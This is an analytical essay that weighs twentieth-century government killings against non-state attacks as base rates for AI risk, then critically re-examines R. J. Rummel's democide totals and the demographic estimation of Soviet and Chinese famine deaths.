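# Twentieth-century state killing and non-state attacks as base rates for AI risk

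## The argument from historical death tolls

The argument from historical death tolls concerns who should control artificial intelligence. In the twentieth century, governments killed roughly 100 million civilians or more through executions, camps and famine. Terrorists and other private attackers killed far fewer. Some writers infer that AI is less worrying when many people control it than when a few do, especially if those few run a state. This inference bears on whether governments should license the training of the most capable AI models, how closely anyone should watch what private users do with them, and whether developers should publish model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy and run).

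The political scientist R. J. Rummel coined the word *democide* for the murder of people by a government. It includes deaths from camps, forced labour and famines that the government caused or knowingly worsened, but not deaths in combat. Rummel's total for the century is well above 100 million. Here, *AI misuse* means the use of AI by individuals or non-state groups to cause serious harm. *AI-enabled state abuse* means the use of AI by those who control a state to repress or kill people, or to seize or keep power. Such abuse already happens. An academic writing for The Conversation points to Xinjiang, where AI is an integral part of the Chinese state's oppression of the Uyghur population.

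### The steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. In the twentieth century governments killed on the order of 100 million people outside combat, and perhaps many more.
2. Non-state attackers killed a tiny fraction of that number.
3. The motives and institutions behind those killings will also govern the use of AI. Rulers will still want to keep power and remake their societies, and private attackers will still be few and badly organised.
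4. So AI under concentrated control is the greater danger.

The death tolls in the first two steps are very far apart. The attacks of September 11, 2001, the deadliest in the history of terrorism, killed about 3,000 people, and it would take more than thirty thousand attacks of that size to kill 100 million. Even if the government toll were overcounted by a factor of two or three, it would still be the larger one. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3, which is a prediction.

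The opposing view is that AI changes what small groups can do, so their low death toll in the past is a poor guide to the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this argument at length. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* illustrates the extreme case with a parable about a nuclear weapon that anyone can build from car engine parts, and that destroys a hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake.

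### Writers who start from the toll

None of the writers below makes the whole argument. Each holds a part of it, and the parts differ a good deal.

The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The totalitarian threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), contains an early version of the argument's first step. He writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians. He puts the Soviet toll at about 20 million, the Nazi toll at 25 million and the toll of Maoist China at 65 million, of whom 30 million starved in the Great Leap Forward. These are historians' estimates, and Caplan warns that the first two are hard to compare because scholars could investigate most Nazi crimes from 1945 but had to wait until the 1990s to document the Soviet ones. He thinks the true Soviet toll was probably higher than the Nazi one.

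Caplan, though, is interested in how long such regimes can last. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. In his account, their successors relaxed the terror largely because party elites could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He argues that a world government would remove that comparison, and that brain scans, genetic screening and life extension for the dictator might keep sceptics from ever reaching the top of the party. He gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The figure drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one.

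His advice on new technology comes close to step 4. He recommends freedom for individuals and heavy scrutiny of government, and gives genetic engineering as an example. A government could use it to breed for obedience, whereas parents who choose their children's traits will want many different things, leaving the population about as varied as it is today.

Caplan's chapter stops well short of the full argument. He gives no death toll for terrorism to compare with the toll for governments, and he mentions AI only in passing, chiefly in a footnote. There he responds to Bostrom's suggestion that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan finds this highly implausible because modern communications would stop the first country from keeping its monopoly long enough. He also concedes that drugs or genetic engineering could make a future totalitarian state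 less violent than earlier ones, since a docile population needs less terror. This makes deaths a poor measure of the danger, because the worst regime might kill rather few people. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over his own scenario and that nuclear war was the only threat in the volume that gave him pause.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), which Stephen Clare wrote for 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with a large social impact, makes AI central to the argument. Clare lists atrocities from the Holocaust to the war crimes of Imperial Japan. He first puts the death toll at tens of millions, perhaps over 100 million, but later in the same profile he drops the "perhaps". In his newsletter for the organisation, *Why Orwell would hate AI*, he goes directly from the 100 million dead to the claim that totalitarian regimes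 could be far worse in future because AI may be so useful to dictators.

Clare's reasons are more specific than the toll. Totalitarian regimes have fallen to outside enemies, to internal resistance or to a change of leader, and AI might remove each of these threats. It could give one state a decisive military lead. It could make resistance impossible to organise. An AI system could also go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. (On surveillance he and Caplan part company. Caplan thought better surveillance unlikely to make such regimes last longer, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had been enough to keep a nation in fear.)

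Clare then attempts a rough estimate for the next century or so:

- a 25% chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible
- a 25% chance that some leader or group tries it
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds

Multiplying these gives about 0.3%. The calculation doesn't include a death count, since the 100 million deaths bear on how bad the outcome would be but not on how likely it is. Clare ranks stable totalitarianism somewhat below his organisation's top priorities because he thinks it is less likely than some other catastrophes. He also accepts that the world may need shared institutions to monitor advanced AI, perhaps with the power to shut systems down remotely. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile explicitly left open whether protection against advanced bioweapons is worth the risk that surveillance poses to political freedom. So the organisation cites the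 death toll but does not draw the conclusion in step 4.

One of Clare's scenarios weakens the case for wide access to AI, a policy that people often attach to that conclusion. He points out that a totalitarian government could buy, copy or steal the decisive technology rather than invent it, and then entrench itself at home. If that is right, wide access to AI does not by itself weaken states, because governments can download open models as easily as individuals can.

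The comparison in step 2 also appears in libertarian writing on the state in general. An article in Mises Wire, the Mises Institute's online magazine, reproduces a list of mass killings that anarchists did not commit, which its author attributes to the economist Robert Higgs. The list includes the Armenian genocide, the Ukrainian famine, the Nazi camps, the Great Leap Forward and Cambodia. It also includes the fire-bombing of German and Japanese cities and the trade sanctions on Iraq, so it covers more than Caplan counted. But anarchists have rarely commanded an army or a police force, so the list cannot show whether they were unwilling to kill on this scale or just unable to. A writer for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) does discuss AI, and wonders how it could be worse than governments whose record is "bathed in blood and woe". But that compares governments with AI itself and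 leaves out people who misuse AI.

### Writers who warn of concentrated power

Other writers reach something like step 4 without using death tolls. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, does so in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. He argues that such a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee that such a tool won't be used for harm. The only way to prevent misuse would be to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a narrow service built on top of it. Whoever kept full access would have far more power than everyone else. Others would try to get the same access through bribery, blackmail or theft, or by spending about $100 million to train their own model. Howard concludes that the richest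 and the least scrupulous would end up with the strongest AI, and the rest of society would lack the means to defend itself.

Howard makes one generalisation from history, that large differences in power have led to violence and to the subservience of whole societies, but he attaches no death toll to it. He worries first about the companies that train the models, and about groups that "could become more powerful than any state", rather than about governments. Twentieth-century democide supports his argument only by analogy, since no private company of that period had anything like the coercive power of Stalin's Soviet Union. He proposes regulating risky uses and supporting open-source models, betting that most people will use them to create and to protect.

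Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State* blames the state more bluntly. It argues that AI experts who warn of "bad actors" overlook the one with the worst record, but it gives no figures for that record. It also notes that US government agencies funded the early research on neural networks and that leading AI companies now supply their models to defence and intelligence agencies, which complicates any neat division between private and state control. The article accepts that AI could also strengthen citizens against the state by making budgets and legislation easier to check, and says much depends on whether future systems are open, decentralised and encrypted.

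The death counts can do little to support Howard's argument or this second Mises Wire author's, so a mistake in the counts would only slightly weaken either.

### Reference classes and base rates

The death-toll argument uses past frequencies to estimate future risk, as insurers do. An insurer estimates the chance that a nineteen-year-old driver will crash next year from the share of nineteen-year-old drivers who crashed in past years. Those past drivers are the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate the frequency of a future event. The share who crashed is the *base rate*. The argument treats twentieth-century governments as the reference class for future governments with AI, and twentieth-century attackers as the reference class for future misusers of AI.

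But the nineteen-year-old also lives in a village, drives an old car and has never had a speeding fine. Village drivers and drivers of old cars crash at different rates, and the statistics don't show which rate applies to her. This is the *reference-class problem*. John Venn, the Victorian logician, noticed that any individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This advice is of limited help because narrow classes contain few cases, and two of them may overlap without either containing the other.

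The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007) that versions of the other main accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, run into the same difficulty as Reichenbach's theory. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional on some description of the case, which makes asking for "the" probability of a crash an incomplete question. He concedes that people must still work out which description should guide a decision.

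Caplan's figures show how much the average death toll depends on the choice of reference class. His three regimes account for about 110 million deaths, or some 37 million each. Spread over two hundred governments, the same deaths average a little over half a million each. People will disagree about which class an AI licensing office in a present-day democracy belongs to. Those who fear the office will choose the three regimes, while those who propose it will want to narrow the class of all governments to exclude Stalin's and Mao's.

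The non-state toll also depends on how the category is defined. "Non-state" usually suggests terrorists, but it could also include societies that had no state. A reader's comment on Econlib (2017) quotes an estimate that, at the death rates of non-state societies, warfare in the twentieth century would have killed 2 billion people instead of 100 million. A blog comment is weak evidence for the number, and warfare differs from democide. Still, on this estimate, counting stateless societies instead of terrorists changes the non-state toll from a tiny one to a projected one twenty times larger than the toll of states.

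The argument depends on how large each death toll is, how much a single case could change it, and whether it applies to AI. Close to half of the deaths that Caplan ascribes to Maoist China were famine deaths, which researchers have to estimate from population records. Without the Chinese deaths, Caplan's total would fall by more than half, and one successful attack with a pathogen could greatly increase the figure for non-state attackers. Whether either toll applies to AI depends on whether private attackers killed so few people because few of them wanted to kill many or because they lacked the means. It also depends on how closely the governments that will control AI resemble the ones that did the killing.

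## Rummel's count of people killed by governments

R. J. Rummel, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, spent about eight years gathering figures on killing by governments. In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) explains that he took up the count to test a theory that democracies are inherently less violent than other governments. Such a test needs figures for every government, gathered in the same way, but it can tolerate large errors in any one of them. Writers who quote his world total as a fact about the century need more accurate figures than he did.

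### What he counted as democide

Rummel modelled democide on the law of murder. His definition centres on the "intentional killing of an unarmed or disarmed person by government agents" carrying out policy or orders from above. Murder can also result from reckless disregard for life, as when a parent lets a baby die of malnutrition, so he counted deaths in labour camps and in some famines as murder.

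Rummel left out soldiers who died in combat, armed rebels and rioters, civilians who died in attacks on military targets, and people executed after genuine trials for crimes such as murder. He included civilians killed in indiscriminate bombing of cities, so his count covers democracies' bombing of Germany and Japan. It also covers American massacres in the Philippines and deaths in British concentration camps in South Africa. He roughly estimated that democracies killed 2 million foreigners, a little over 1% of the world total he published in 1994. He called the work behind that estimate preliminary.

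The political scientist Barbara Harff, who compiled her own data on genocides, assessed Rummel's work in *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide* (2017). She observes that Rummel infers intent from outcomes, so he is likely to count deaths that follow inevitably from a government's action. She thinks this avoids some sterile disputes. For example, some scholars denied that the Khmer Rouge had committed genocide in Cambodia because killers and victims belonged to the same ethnic group, an objection that doesn't apply to democide. The wider definition also produces larger numbers. Harff puts the victims of the Holocaust, counted strictly as people killed for their ethnic, racial, religious or national identity, at about 5.5 million. Rummel's figure for Nazi Germany is 20.9 million, which includes prisoners of war and political victims.

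Rummel also defines government broadly, counting rebels and warlords who control territory as de facto governments. For example, his figures for the Chinese Communists include about 3.5 million people they killed before they came to rule the country in 1949. Comparing his total with the toll of non-state attacks therefore counts some killing by non-state groups as killing by governments.

### From published estimates to a total

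Rummel based his counts on other people's estimates. For *Death by Government* and the three books before it, he recorded almost 8,200 estimates from over a thousand sources and did more than 4,200 calculations on them. He set a low, a middle and a high figure for each episode, then added up the lows, middles and highs separately to get three totals for each regime. People quote the middle totals.

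For many years of the Soviet labour camps, for example, Rummel's sources gave only the number of prisoners, so he needed a death rate to apply to them. *61,911,000 Victims*, the opening chapter of his book on the Soviet Union, describes how he chose one. He collected the annual death rates that other authors had published and used the lowest as his low rate. His high rate was the average of all the higher ones, excluding a few extreme values, and his middle rate was the average of the rates between those two. This gave low, middle and high rates of 10%, 20% and 28% a year. He multiplied these rates by estimates of the camp population, then averaged the results with published estimates of camp deaths. He found no death rates for prisoners on their way to the camps, so he took the rates for deported families and cut them by about two-thirds, since most of the prisoners in transit were able-bodied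 men.

Adding up episodes can also count the same deaths twice. In *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide*, Rummel had some estimates of "anti-communists" killed by Tito's government and others of Croats killed by it, and many victims were both. He guessed that 75% of the low figure for Croats duplicated deaths he had already counted, along with 50% of the middle figure and 25% of the high one. He also guessed at death rates in Yugoslav prisons and camps, assuming that between 1% and 5% of inmates died each year up to 1955 and half that share in the following decade. The resulting range is 17,000 to 206,000 deaths.

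The final ranges are very wide. For the Soviet Union, the low total is 28.3 million, the middle 61.9 million and the high 126.9 million. Rummel thought both ends highly improbable, since hundreds of very low (or very high) estimates would all have to be correct at once. This is a good argument if the errors in the estimates are independent. But if most of the sources share a mistake, such as overestimating how many people were in the camps, their estimates will be wrong in the same direction and the truth may lie outside the range.

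Rummel checked his totals mainly against experts' estimates. He called a set of figures valid if the low and high bracketed those estimates and the middle figure was near their centre or somewhat below it. Passing this check shows that he summarised the literature fairly, but not that the literature was right. Rummel himself wrote that his middle estimates were certainly wrong, "perhaps off by many millions", and that even the lows and highs might not be low or high enough.

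### The totals and how they grew

*Death by Government* gives a world total of 169,198,000 for the years 1900 to 1987. These are the main entries, in the middle estimates:

| Regime | Deaths (millions) |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 61.9 |
| People's Republic of China | 35.2 |
| Nazi Germany | 20.9 |
| Nationalist China | 10.2 |
| Japan | 6.0 |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 2.0 |
| Turkey | 1.9 |
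| Vietnam | 1.7 |
| Poland | 1.6 |
| Pakistan | 1.5 |
| Yugoslavia under Tito | 1.1 |

The top four regimes account for about three-quarters of the world total, and the Soviet Union alone for more than a third. The blog post *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) reproduces Rummel's list by ruler, whose top four are Stalin with over 42 million deaths, Mao with nearly 38 million, Hitler with nearly 21 million and Chiang Kai-shek with over 10 million. These four account for roughly two-thirds of the 169 million. A large error in any of their counts would noticeably change the world total, unlike an error in the count for Tito or Pol Pot.

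Extending the count to 1999 brought the total to 174 million. Rummel then made two much larger changes, adding 38 million for the Chinese famine of 1958–1962 and 50 million for colonial rule. He announced them in two emails in late 2005, which a colleague published as the web page *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China* (Rummel, 2005). Rummel's own web page, *20th Century Democide*, adds the three figures to reach 262 million.

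The famine had previously counted for nothing. Rummel had believed that Mao's policies caused it but that Mao was misled about the harvests, and that the Party stopped exporting food and began importing it once investigators reported mass starvation. On that view the famine was a disaster of policy and fell outside democide. Then he read *Mao: The Unknown Story*, a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, which persuaded him that Mao had known from the beginning and had not cared. He also gave up his own estimate of the deaths, 27 million, for their 38 million. So 27 million of the addition came from a change of mind about what Mao knew, and 11 million from accepting a higher count. (How researchers estimate famine deaths, and whether these belong in a count of killings, is a subject of its own.)

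The colonial figure rests on much less evidence. When Rummel went back through his tables, he found only 870,000 deaths for all the European colonies in Africa and Asia after 1900. Rummel had recorded a low estimate of 25,000 for the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as his personal possession. Other estimates of the deaths there ranged from 3 million to over 21 million, and Rummel settled on 10 million. He then reasoned that all the colonial powers had used forced labour, that forced labour kills, and that colonial Africa had been like one giant system of labour camps. On that basis, he said he was "willing to estimate" about 50 million colonial deaths in all.

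That leaves about 40 million deaths outside the Congo, which he did not break down by colony or year, although he usually listed every source and calculation line by line. The 10 million for the Congo is also doubtful as a twentieth-century figure. It matches an estimate by the writer Adam Hochschild that starts in 1885, so some of those people died before 1900.

The addition is also hard to reconcile with his figure of 2 million for democracies. Britain, France and Belgium held many of these colonies, and if even a tenth of the 50 million died under their rule, the figure for democracies would more than triple. Rummel replied that a colonial administration could work like a dictatorship inside a democracy, with secret files, tight control over visitors and almost unchecked power over its subjects. That may well be true, but it means that a country's elections at home are a poor guide to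 how its officials treat people who cannot vote for them.

### The dispute over Yugoslavia

In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), the most detailed test of a single case, Tomislav Dulić examined the sources behind Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia and concluded that the sources were largely hearsay and unscholarly claims by highly biased authors. He also compared the figures with demographic research from the former Yugoslavia and found Rummel's middle estimates much too high. By his account, these estimates even conflicted with Rummel's own figures for the country's population deficit, the gap between the population expected from earlier growth and the population counted in later censuses.

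Rummel's worksheet gives some support to this criticism. He found only three published estimates of how many people Tito's regime killed in total, and all three were below his own range of 585,000 to 2,130,000. He noted that two of them covered only part of the killing and that the third gave no basis for its figure, and he kept his higher figures, which he had reached by adding up separate categories of victim.

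Odder still, Rummel based his estimate of killings by the Chetniks, Serb guerrillas who fought Tito's Partisans, partly on a figure he had good reason to reject. Ivo Omrčanin claimed that the Chetniks had killed 500,000 Croats. Omrčanin was a former official in the foreign ministry of the wartime Croatian puppet state, whose forces fought the Chetniks. Rummel wrote that the claim troubled him, that Omrčanin neither justified nor explained it, and that he could find no other figure close to it. He still used it as his high estimate and set his middle estimate at a fifth of it, or 100,000.

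Dulić also criticized the assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. Suppose three authors put the deaths in a massacre at 10,000, 20,000 and 300,000. The average is 110,000, more than five times the middle figure. No low estimate can balance the 300,000, because estimates can't go below zero, while a partisan author can go as high as they like. Averaging works well when authors make honest mistakes of similar size in both directions, but it works badly for atrocities, where exiles and enemies of a regime may have reasons to exaggerate and the regime has reasons to hide the evidence.

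Rummel (2004) replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Peace Research* with *One-Thirteenth of a Data Point Does Not a Generalization Make*. He welcomed the assessment of his sources but objected that Dulić had generalised from one regime to all 218 in the data. He added that Dulić had tested only 1944 to 1948, under 13% of the period the Yugoslav estimate covers, had mixed in war deaths and killings by other factions, and had offered no total of his own for the whole period. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) responded that he had been quoting Rummel or using Rummel's data, and that Rummel had avoided the central complaint about the quality of the sources. Dulić left open whether better sources would change the results very much.

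Rummel was right that one regime cannot show whether his world total is reliable, since Tito's 1.1 million is well under 1% of it. But he applied the same procedure to every regime, and a procedure that gives weight to unsupported high claims in Yugoslavia could have done so elsewhere. In a 1996 review, Harff had already written that Rummel's numbers were almost always "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses".

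Harff's later assessment, from 2017, is milder. She calls the data collection monumental and credits Rummel with reporting a range of estimates for each event. She had grown less patient with country experts who criticise global data, since case studies are scarce, estimates vary greatly and perpetrators seldom keep honest records. She had seen how much careful estimates can change in her own work on Cambodia, where she began with 1.9 to 3 million deaths and lowered her figure after finding a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. In her view, researchers looking for patterns across 190 countries neither expect nor need precision. That is a fair defence of Rummel's data for his purpose, but a weaker one for estimating how many people died.

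### Stalin and the Soviet archives

Rummel published his Soviet count in 1990, before historians had proper access to the Soviet archives. He attributed about 42.7 million deaths to Stalin. He conceded that this seemed too high compared with earlier estimates, since it exceeded even one author's high estimate of 40 million.

Rummel defended his figure for Stalin's rule by examining the best known of the lower estimates, the historian Robert Conquest's 20 million. Conquest had called this a minimum that might need raising by half. Rummel argued that it left out 5 million people whom the regime had deliberately starved in Ukraine, most of the executions outside the Great Terror of the late 1930s, and the people who died in later deportations. His main objection was that Conquest had undercounted deaths in the camps. Conquest estimated 12 million camp deaths between 1936 and 1950, while Rummel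 estimated 32.6 million for the whole of Stalin's rule, about three-quarters of his total.

The archives undermined Rummel's estimate for the Soviet Union. In the last years of the Soviet Union, Russian researchers began to publish considerably lower counts of camp prisoners than Rummel's, and other historians have widely accepted them. Most scholars now estimate that Stalin's regime killed between 6 and 9 million people. Rummel's figure is nearly five times the top of that range.

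To guard against such an error, Rummel ran one test in which he cut the death rates for the camps, transit and deportation by three-quarters, to levels far below any in the literature. His middle total for the Soviet Union fell only from 61.9 million to 41.6 million, and he took this as a sign that the scale of the killing did not depend on the rates he had chosen. But he had averaged each calculated camp toll with published estimates of camp deaths, which the test did not change. He also did not vary the number of prisoners, which he put at between 9 and 12.3 million for the war years, so the test could not show whether that number was much too high.

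Rummel's range was also wrong. He gave 24 million Soviet citizens killed as an absolute minimum for 1917 to 1987, and he attributed most of those deaths to Stalin's years. The archival figure for Stalin's years is at least 15 million below that minimum.

Rummel didn't revise his Soviet figure of 61.9 million and was still using it in his 2005 emails. In those emails he raised his total for China, largely because of one biography. Both revisions he announced there were upward.

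In 1993, Rummel defended his numbers in general terms. He wrote that even full access to the communist archives would not let anyone calculate the deaths precisely, and that experts still differed by over 40% on the number of Jews whom the Nazis killed, despite far better records. His totals looked exact, he said, only because he had added up dozens of subtotals without rounding. He thought such work could give "a probable order of magnitude" and a rough idea of which regimes had killed more than others. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so even the Stalin figure is just about acceptable by that standard. His rough ranking of the regimes is harder to defend.

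### A corrected total

The calculation below takes the weakest parts out of Rummel's 262 million. It removes both of the 2005 additions and replaces his figure for Stalin with the upper archival figure.

| Step | Change (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Rummel's total after 2005 | | 262 |
| Remove the Chinese famine | −38 | 224 |
| Remove the colonial addition | −50 | 174 |
| Reduce Stalin from 43 to 9 | −34 | 140 |

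The result, 140 million, should not be treated as a best estimate. Removing the famine is right only if none of those deaths belong in the count, and adding it back at Rummel's earlier figure of 27 million would give 167 million. Removing the colonial addition leaves only the original 870,000 deaths for all the colonies, which is surely too few if several million people died in the Congo alone.

Other corrections would lower the total further. It still includes about 19 million deaths attributed to the Soviet government that are not in the Stalin figure: 7 million foreigners, and 12 million citizens who died before or after his rule. Rummel estimated these in the same way, and if they are inflated to the same degree, the total drops to about 125 million. Historians who put Stalin's killings at 6 to 9 million put Nazi Germany's at 11 million or more, compared with Rummel's 20.9 million, partly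 because they count fewer kinds of death. Using 11 million would also bring the total down to roughly 115 million. If all the remaining figures in the data were double the true numbers, the total would be about 70 million.

The first step of the death-toll argument, that governments killed on the order of 100 million people outside combat, holds up reasonably well. A reader can reject Rummel's sources for Yugoslavia, his camp figures and both of his late additions and still get a total of that order. The Holocaust historian Yehuda Bauer said that cutting Rummel's figures by 10, 20 or even 30% would not change his general conclusions. The correction from 174 to 140 million is a cut of about 20%.

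Several of Rummel's more specific claims do not hold up. He said that governments had murdered six times as many people as died in combat during the century. With 140 million deaths and his own figure of about 41 million for combat, the ratio is between three and four. In 1993 he attributed nearly two-thirds of all democide to communists, but correcting the Stalin figure alone reduces their share to a little over half. At 9 million, Stalin also falls below Hitler and Chiang Kai-shek in the ranking of rulers, although the comparison with Chiang is unfair because no archival correction has been applied to Rummel's figure for him. The figures are too uneven in quality to support a ranking of these regimes.

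The correction has much less effect on how concentrated the deaths are. Four of the 218 regimes in Rummel's data (the Chinese Communists, the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China) still account for about 70% of the corrected total of 140 million.

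## Famine deaths estimated from population records

Executions leave orders, lists and graves, but researchers mostly have to estimate famine deaths from the population shortfall in censuses and registers. They then have to decide how many of those deaths to attribute to the government. Depending on the estimate and the share attributed to the government, the Chinese famine of 1959–61 alone can add anywhere from zero to 45 million deaths to the toll for governments.

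### The method

Demographers begin with one census from before the famine and one from after it. The second population equals the first plus births, minus deaths, plus or minus migrants. Anyone who knows the other terms can therefore solve for the deaths:

deaths = first census + births + net immigration − second census

Demographers use registers and later surveys to help estimate how many of the deaths between censuses occurred in each year. They then choose a normal death rate, calculate how many people would have died at that rate, and subtract this number from the estimated deaths to get *excess mortality*.

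Comparing censuses can miss infant deaths. A baby who is born after the first census and starves before the second appears in neither, and if the local register also missed the birth, the calculation misses the death. Migration can inflate the estimate, since Kazakhs who fled the Soviet Union are missing from the later census just as those who died are. Famines also reduce births. China's famine prevented or delayed about 30 million births, which should count toward population loss but not the death toll.

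An estimate of famine deaths can depend heavily on the death rate assumed to be normal. A hypothetical country of 650 million people, about the population of China in 1959, would have 42.9 million deaths from all causes over three famine years if its death rate averaged 22 per 1,000 a year.

| Assumed normal rate (per 1,000) | Expected deaths (millions) | Excess deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.5 | 23.4 |
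| 12 | 23.4 | 19.5 |
| 14 | 27.3 | 15.6 |

Raising the assumed normal death rate from 10 to 14 per thousand lowers the estimated toll by nearly 8 million. Either rate is hard to rule out for a poor country whose death rate was falling quickly before the famine, as China's was. Treating the last good year as normal gives a low rate and a high toll, while averaging over the previous decade gives a higher rate and a lower toll.

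The normal death rate matters less for the Soviet famine, which was shorter and had a sharper peak. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reports a death rate in Ukraine of 18 per 1,000 in normal years, about 22 in 1932 and about 60 in 1933. For 32 million people, that gives about 1.5 million excess deaths. Using the normal rate in Russia and Belarus, 22 per 1,000, gives 1.2 million. But demographers' estimates for Ukraine range from 2.6 to 3.9 million. Deaths missing from the registers presumably explain most of the gap, so estimates of the Ukrainian toll depend mainly on how many unregistered deaths researchers add.

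### The main estimates

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. The low figure comes from the demographer Ansley Coale and was published in 1981, before China's 1982 census. Judith Banister estimated 30 million in 1987. By then, the census and a large fertility survey had made it possible to reconstruct yearly births and deaths and correct for gaps in the registers. The historian Frank Dikötter estimated 45 million in 2010 after working in provincial, county and city archives. Local files can reveal deaths that never reached the national statistics, but a national total has to be extrapolated from them, and the places with surviving files may not be typical. A few published estimates fall well outside this range, from under 4 million to 55 million.

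Estimates for the whole Soviet Union run from 5 to 10.8 million deaths. Robert Conquest's figure of 7 million, from before the archives opened, is still the most cited. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, economic historians who used the archives extensively, put the toll at 5.5 to 6.5 million, and a group of Russian historical demographers put it at 7.2 to 10.8 million. Kazakhstan accounts for 1 to 1.5 million of the deaths but has no reliable mortality records for those years.

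A figure of about 8.5 million, sometimes included in lists of famine deaths, also counts peasants whom the state had arrested, deported or resettled, most of whom survived. Michael Ellman's *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent in the Soviet Famine* (2005) reached it by adding about 3 million of these peasants to 5.7 million famine deaths, then adjusting for overlap. Rummel's figure of 5 million deliberately starved in Ukraine is also too high by current estimates.

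The Bengal famine of 1943 occurred under British rule, during wartime. Estimates of the deaths range from 800,000 to 3.8 million, and a common one is 2.1 million in a province of about 60 million people. Japan's occupation of Burma had cut off rice imports, and wartime demand pushed up prices. In the economist Amartya Sen's account, as summarised by Meng and colleagues, part of the trouble was that rural wage workers could not buy food from places that had a surplus. Many victims died of malaria and other diseases, so the estimated toll depends partly on how long after the worst hunger researchers keep counting deaths. The official inquiry emphasised natural causes and declined to blame the British government, but later critics have put much more weight on the government's wartime policies.

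At 2.1 million deaths, Bengal lost about 35 people per 1,000. The figure for Ukraine was between 82 and 122.

### Grain procurement as a cause

In China and the Soviet Union, the state took grain from peasants to feed the towns, pay for imports and build up reserves. Economists have used differences between regions to estimate how much this contributed to famine deaths.

Meng and colleagues compared the food left in the Chinese countryside after procurement with the food it needed. On average, the countryside kept almost three times the amount needed to prevent mass death. A general shortage therefore can't explain the famine, and some places must have had far less food than others. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the provinces that produced more grain per person, but only during the famine.

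Officials exaggerated harvests during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation, so false figures could have produced this pattern. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated production from weather, growing conditions, land and population. They also looked at counties, using the number of people born in each year who were still alive in 1990 as a sign of how badly a county had suffered. Counties with good conditions for growing grain also suffered more.

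One explanation for why people starved in more productive regions is that the government set procurement levels in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from those regions. Suppose region A normally grows 400 kg of grain per person and region B, with the same population, grows 300 kg. The state takes 200 kg per person from A and 100 kg from B, leaving both with 200 kg. Then both harvests fall by a quarter, but the quotas stay the same. A grows 300 kg and keeps 100 kg, while B grows 225 kg and keeps 125 kg. If people need 110 kg to survive, people in A starve and people in B do not, even though A grew more and an equal split of the remaining grain would have given everyone 112.5 kg, just enough to survive.

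Meng and colleagues calculate that the inflexibility of the procurement system explains 32–43% of the deaths, or about 10 to 13 million if the total was 30 million. They also cite Kung and Chen, who attribute about 16% of the deaths to political radicalism, which raised procurement in some regions. This is good evidence that the procurement system killed people, but little evidence of what Mao knew. The system's inflexibility makes it more plausible that he did not know, at least at first, because part of the explanation is that the central government could not respond quickly to a bad harvest.

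Markevich and colleagues studied nineteen provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. In simplified form, they estimated:

death rate in the following year = β × (Ukrainian share × famine) + γ × (grain per person × famine) + controls

The variable "famine" equals one for the 1932 harvest and zero for other years. The controls account for each province's usual death rate, changes that affected every province in the same year, and the size of the urban population. γ should be negative if poor harvests caused the deaths, and β should be positive if Ukrainians died at higher rates than others with the same harvest.

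Markevich and colleagues found no sign that provinces with less grain suffered more. But they estimate that an entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than a province with no Ukrainians but the same weather and urban share. Ukrainians in Russia and Belarus also fared badly. When two provinces had similar harvests, the state took more grain from the one with the larger Ukrainian share, which accounts for about half of the difference in deaths. The researchers calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine deaths would have been 92% lower in Ukraine and 77% lower in the three republics together.

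Those percentages assume that nobody else would have died instead. To support that assumption, Markevich and colleagues estimate that Ukraine's 1932 harvest came to 0.79 kg of grain per person per day, against a need of 0.778 kg, and that the other republics had about 1 kg. Ukraine's margin is under 2%, so ordinary storage and transport losses of about 5% would eliminate it, and the harvest figure also includes grain needed as seed for the next crop. But the official standard of need allowed for hard physical work, and people can survive on less. If the grain had stayed in Ukraine, there would probably still have been widespread hunger, but far fewer deaths.

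Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine*, a blog post, describes research in which Naumenko attributes the poor harvest to collectivisation, the forced merging of family farms into large collective ones. She found that weather did not predict the fall in Ukraine's harvest, and that more collectivised districts had more deaths in 1933. However, Naumenko and her co-authors later pointed out that this research compared districts at a single point in time, so it could not separate famine deaths from normal ones.

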